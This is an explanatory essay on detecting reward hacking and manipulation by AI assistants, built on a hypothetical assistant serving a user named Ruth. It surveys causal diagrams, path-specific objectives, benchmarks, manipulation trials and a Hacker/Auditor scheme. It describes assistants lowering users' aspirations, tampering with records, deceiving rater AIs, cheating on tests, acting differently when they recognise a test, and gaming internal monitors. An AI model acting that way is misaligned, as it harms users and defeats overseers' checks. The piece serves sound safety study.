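By following up with people, a company can detect harm from an assistant only after it has talked to them, perhaps for months. The company can look for some kinds of gaming earlier, starting by examining the reward before training begins.

### Drawing the incentives

A *causal influence diagram* is a drawing of what affects what, with arrows from causes to effects. It has points for the system's decision, its reward and everything relevant in between. Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) use these diagrams in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* to work out what a system can have an incentive to observe or control. By their rule, a system can have an incentive to control anything that lies on a path of arrows from its decision to its reward.

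In the diagram for the life-satisfaction assistant, the decision is what the assistant says to Ruth. Arrows run from that decision to her circumstances, her aspirations and her mood when the questionnaire arrives. All three affect her answer, which affects the stored record and then the reward. If the assistant fills in the form for her, another arrow runs directly from the assistant to the record. If dull replies can drive unhappy users away, an arrow also runs from the replies to which users answer, and another from there to the average.

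Everything in this drawing lies on a path to the reward, so the company knows before training that the assistant may have an incentive to change Ruth's aspirations, even if nobody has thought of how it could do so. But the assistant may also have an incentive to change her circumstances, which the company wants it to improve. The drawing doesn't show which incentives are harmful or how strong they are, and it can't reveal a path that the company forgot to draw.

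Ward, Everitt and colleagues point out in *Reward Hacking from a Causal Perspective* that any reward based on human feedback has this structure, even in a single exchange, because people see a response before they judge it. Giving raters a second AI that warns them about errors and manipulation may make them harder to fool. But the first AI can still influence its reward through the rater, and it now has an incentive to deceive the second AI as well.

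The company can remove some arrows. For example, if the company sends the questionnaire itself, the assistant no longer writes the record. But the company can't remove the arrow from conversation to aspirations without ending the conversations.

### Removing credit for changed wants

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes a way to stop rewarding the AI for the effect that arrow represents, without preventing the effect itself. The method has four steps.

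1. Mark the parts of the world that the system shouldn't use as a means to a higher reward. Farquhar and colleagues call a part *delicate* if it is hard to say what it should be like and easy to do harm by influencing it deliberately.
2. Choose a default way for the system to behave, and estimate how the delicate part would develop under it.
3. Calculate the reward that the system's actual behaviour would have earned if the delicate part had developed in that default way.
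4. Train the system on the calculated reward.

Suppose the company marks Ruth's aspiration as delicate and estimates that it would have stayed at 5 by default. The table uses the simplified score from earlier, 5 + (life − aspiration).

| What the assistant does | Life | Aspiration | Ordinary score | Path-specific score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Helps with her job and debts | 8 | 5 | 8 | 8 |
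| Persuades her to expect less | 6 | 3 | 8 | 6 |
| Tells her about better jobs, and she gets one | 8 | 7 | 6 | 8 |

The assistant now gets no credit for persuasion. The last row is just as useful, because under the ordinary score the assistant got no credit for showing Ruth more possibilities and finding her a better job.

Ward and colleagues explain that penalising changes in what people want gives a system a reason to stop them developing new interests, whereas a path-specific objective gives it no reason either to change their wants or to preserve them. With a path-specific objective, the assistant may still change Ruth's wants as a side effect of something else.

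Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the idea with an agent that wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point and the short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and collects 10. If the person's position is marked as delicate, the agent takes the long way and collects 1. But if the person ends up in the river by accident, it takes the short way. Similarly, an assistant with this objective would have no reason to talk Ruth out of wanting a day job, but it could make use of the change if she stopped wanting one on her own.

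They also tested the method on a simulated recommender whose users became more interested in whatever topics it showed them. Compared with ordinary training, path-specific training slowed the drift in users' preferences without a meaningful loss of accuracy. Some drift remained, since even a recommender that chose topics at random caused some. The method makes a system safe only if the delicate part is also *stable*, meaning that unintended influence is unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people meet influences from many directions. Ruth's expectations may be less stable if she talks to the same assistant every night.

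The causal model is the harder problem, because the company has to know which things affect which and have some way to observe Ruth's aspirations. It also needs the default in step 2, so it again has to decide what to compare her with. Experiments can't supply all of this once effects run over more than one step. Suppose Ruth gets a day job in the first month, which improves her later circumstances and also raises what she expects from life. The calculation has to include the improvement in her circumstances but keep her expectations as they would have been without the job. No trial can put a person in both positions, so the company would have to simulate her or make further assumptions.

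Someone must also decide what is delicate, and a simple hedonist might not include aspirations.

### Testing behaviour in short conversations

A company can test how its existing assistant behaves. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 language models for six kinds of behaviour that support people's control over their own lives. A language model wrote 500 test messages for each behaviour. Another model scored the replies, starting each at 10 points and deducting points for each fault it found from a list.

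| Behaviour | The situation in the test | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ask clarifying questions | A request leaves out crucial information | 24.2% |
| Avoid value manipulation | A user has an odd value that conflicts with something like money | 42.1% |
| Correct misinformation | A message contains one false statement | 39.6% |
| Defer important decisions | A user asks the AI to make a major life decision and plans to act on it | 39.2% |
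| Encourage learning | A student asks for guidance without the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain social boundaries | A user asks the AI to be, for example, their partner or financial adviser | 33.0% |

No developer's models did well at everything. Anthropic's had the best scores overall but the lowest for avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. For deferring important decisions, Anthropic's averaged 59.5% and xAI's 17.8%. Newer models weren't always better. Three versions of Claude 3.5 scored around 90% for maintaining social boundaries, but Claude 4 Sonnet scored 12.7%. A company that compared only its models' general abilities would miss this kind of drop.

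The scores depend on contestable judgements. For example, an experienced user may prefer a good guess to a clarifying question, and some people want an AI companion. To check the automated scoring, Sturgeon and colleagues had 468 people assess 900 replies. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between the model's scores and the average human score was 0.58, compared with 0.32 between an individual person's scores and the average of the others'.

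Each test is a single message from an invented user, so it could catch an assistant that tells Ruth to leave her job or agrees to be her boyfriend, but not one that lowers her expectations a little every evening. Sturgeon and colleagues also warn developers not to optimise the scores. An assistant trained to raise them could learn to ask Ruth a clarifying question in every reply, even when it didn't need the answer.

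### Trials of manipulation

Some developers test whether their models can change people's minds. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) concludes that Gemini 3 Pro was more effective at this than material made without generative AI, but not significantly more effective than earlier models. It also concludes that the model stayed below the company's alert threshold. The company describes this part of its framework as exploratory.

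*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) describes the method in detail and extends it to 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated their view of a public policy, an investment or a food supplement from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the topic with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns, while others read one-sided information cards. Afterwards, everyone rated their view again and had a chance to act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

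The model always had a hidden goal, such as winning support for a policy. In one version, it was instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to guilt or false urgency. In the other, it was given the goal without any suggestion of those tactics and was instructed not to deceive anyone. An automated judge found at least one of eight tactics in 30.3% of replies about public policy in the first version and 8.8% in the second.

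The extra tactics didn't reliably make the model more persuasive. On public policy, both versions changed people's views more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two versions. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with smaller changes in belief, and attacks on other groups with larger ones. Counting tactics would therefore give a developer a poor estimate of their effect, but measuring only the effect would miss failed attempts to manipulate people.

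Results also varied with the subject and the country. The model was most effective on investments and least effective on health. On health, people who talked to the version without manipulative instructions were less likely to strengthen their existing view than people who read the cards. Participants in India differed from those in the other two countries in 22 of 24 comparisons. Good results from a trial about investments in one country would therefore be weak evidence about Ruth's conversations on sleep and debt.

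Two limits of the trial matter more for gaming. First, it compared the model with cards, not with an honest chatbot, so the measured effect includes ordinary persuasion. Second, the researchers gave the model its goal. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* classes harmful manipulation as a misuse risk, and the trial suits that concern because it shows what a model can do for someone who wants to steer people. But Ruth's assistant would have learned its habits from a reward, without anyone telling it to. To detect those habits, the company would have to run the trial on the trained assistant with its normal instructions and see which way people's views moved.

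Some developers also compare each model with an earlier one. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 performs comparably to Claude Opus 4.8 in evaluations that cover user wellbeing and other subjects. Such a comparison can show that a new model is worse than the earlier one, but it may not reveal a fault that both models share.

### Changing only the user's vulnerability

Akbulut and colleagues leave studying the exploitation of vulnerable people to future work. A *paired test* is a direct way to look for it. The tester sends the assistant the same message twice, changing only one sign of vulnerability, and compares the replies. Williams and colleagues' two versions of Mateo, the restaurant owner with a temper, are one such pair.

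Suppose a company runs 100 pairs. In 12 of them, only the vulnerable user gets a harmful reply, and in two, only the other user does. In the remaining 86, either both users get a harmful reply or neither does. If vulnerability made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time.

Harm to a small group is easier to detect with simulated users than in a trial with real ones, because the tester can create as many vulnerable users as it needs. Simulation also avoids giving real people the harmful advice.

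The tester still has to guess which detail about the user matters. A test that varied only gullibility would have missed the chatbot that singled out users who liked red. The company could instead vary every item in its stored profiles, one at a time. With 1,000 items and 100 pairs of replies for each, it would need 200,000 replies, which it could generate automatically. At a 1% significance level, it should expect about ten false alarms, so it could repeat any test that found a difference. This method would still miss an assistant that reacts only to a combination of details, or to something the user says later in the conversation.

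An assistant should sometimes reply differently to different users, such as when someone asking about alcohol is recovering from an addiction. The tester therefore needs a standard for judging which differences are harmful. Automated judges can miss subtle cases, as one did when researchers used it to filter training conversations.

All tests of behaviour are also less reliable because some AI systems recognise when someone is testing them, and the reasoning they write out can be incomplete.

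### Training an attacker against the reward

A company can also search for faults in the reward. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) do this by training two AI systems against each other in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*. They start with a finished reward model and keep it fixed.

1. A language model called the Hacker learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly.
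2. A second model, the Auditor, learns to tell the Hacker's exploits from good responses. It reads the reward model's internal activity just before that model produces a score.
3. The Hacker then earns more for responses that also get past the Auditor, and the Auditor keeps learning from the Hacker's new tricks. Old tricks stay in its training data so that it doesn't forget them.
4. The researchers freeze the Auditor and use it while training an ordinary assistant. They multiply each reward by *A*<sup>γ</sup>, where *A* is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that the response is genuine. A larger γ makes the Auditor stricter.

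The Auditor needs examples of good responses and of exploits. For good responses, Beigi and colleagues use ones that people preferred and that also pass a task-specific check. For exploits, they look for Hacker responses that score higher than the preferred response and whose internal activity differs in an unusual way from that of a rejected response.

The Auditor's average estimate was 0.89 for genuine responses and 0.21 for exploits, though both groups had similarly high rewards. With γ = 2, a reward of 0.90 would become 0.71 for a typical genuine response and 0.04 for a typical exploit.

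These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, one of the three models that the researchers trained.

| Measure | Before training | Ordinary training | With a penalty for departing from the original model | With the Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 78.6 |
| Programs that cheat on tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 18.4% |
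| Programming problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 38.4% |

The penalty reduced the gaming but made the assistant less useful. The Auditor reduced the gaming much further, with almost no loss of usefulness. However, cheating on tests was still nearly five times as common as before training. The three models also had only seven or eight billion parameters.

An Auditor can detect an unfamiliar exploit if it resembles one the Auditor was trained on. Beigi and colleagues trained an Auditor on one kind of exploit and tested it on others, measuring how often it rated a random genuine response above a random exploit. Guessing would give 50%. When the Auditor was trained on sycophancy and tested on needlessly long answers, or the reverse, the figure was 75% to 77%. When either the training or the test exploit was cheating on programming tests, the figure fell to between 55% and 62%.

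A Hacker that learned only to cheat on programming tests also became more sycophantic, although nobody had rewarded it for that. Its sycophancy rate was 58.7% instead of 36.2%. A company that finds its assistant cheating on one task therefore has reason to check unrelated ones.

This method would help Ruth's company if it trained its assistant on predictions of her monthly score. A Hacker could search for conversations where the prediction is too high, and an Auditor could learn to discount them. But if lowering Ruth's aspirations really does make her give higher answers, a prediction of a higher score is correct, and the reward model may contain no exploit to find. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that faults in the preference data may need other remedies.

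### Reading internal states

The Auditor is evidence that a model's internal activity can reveal gaming that doesn't show in its output. GPT-4, which read only the response text, scored genuine responses 0.78 on average and exploits 0.34, a smaller gap than the Auditor's.

Its error rate is less certain. Beigi and colleagues report that it misclassified between 4.4% and 8.6% of high-reward responses, depending on the task and the type of error. They also report that it rates a genuine response above an exploit 82% of the time on average. If both results came from the same responses, error rates that low would imply at least 88% rather than 82%, so they may describe a favourable case.

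Even a 7% error rate would be a problem if the Auditor were used as an alarm. If 200 of 10,000 replies were exploits, the Auditor would catch 186 of them but also flag 686 of the 9,800 genuine replies, so about four in five alarms would be false. Errors matter less when the Auditor only adjusts rewards, because genuine replies only need to receive higher rewards than exploits on average.

The Auditor inspects the reward model, not the assistant, so it can't show that an assistant is planning to manipulate someone. Ward and colleagues discuss looking inside the assistant for such plans and adjusting its reward when they appear. In their diagram, the reading then lies on a path from the assistant's internal activity to its reward, so training can favour activity that produces a false reading. As with other held-out measures, a reading is more trustworthy if the company never trains on it.

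### Detecting altered records

Measurement tampering is a different problem because every reading may look good. A detector has to distinguish cases where Ruth's life improved from those where something changed the readings. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) was an early attempt to set test problems for such detectors. It called for better test problems, for experiments that train an AI and measure its success more directly, and for better techniques, including ones that use a model's internal activity.

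In the programming task in Beigi and colleagues' more recent work, a model could tamper in a simple way, by altering the tests instead of solving the problem. The researchers could check whether a program worked by running other tests that the model hadn't seen. Ruth's company has no comparable test of how her life is going, but it can at least protect the record by having her send a copy of her answers to a separate system and comparing the two. That would expose a changed entry even if the company didn't know how the assistant had changed it.

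### What each method has to know in advance

| Method | What the company needs to know first | Whether it could catch an unlisted form of gaming |
|---|---|---|
| Causal diagram | What affects the reward, and through what | Yes, if the form uses a route in the drawing |
| Path-specific objective | The same, plus how people's wants would develop by default | It removes the reward for any method that works through the marked part |
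| HumanAgencyBench | Which behaviours to test and how to score them | Rarely |
| Manipulation trial | Which beliefs and actions to measure | Yes, if the tactic affects one of them |
| Paired test | Which details to vary and what counts as harm | Yes, if one of the details sets it off |
| Reward auditing | Examples of good responses, and the reward model's internal activity | Yes, if it exploits an error in the reward model |
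| Tampering detection | Some readings that it can trust | Yes, if the trusted readings stay out of reach |

The Hacker is the most promising way to find forms of gaming that nobody has listed, because it searches for them. A diagram may show that the assistant could gain by changing Ruth's aspirations, but a Hacker could produce a conversation that changes them. To learn how, it would need to practise on people who can be persuaded, and a company can't ethically let it practise on Ruth. If it practised on simulated users, it would find whatever fooled the simulation, which might not fool people. Researchers could then test the milder tricks on volunteers, but the most harmful ones would be the hardest to test.
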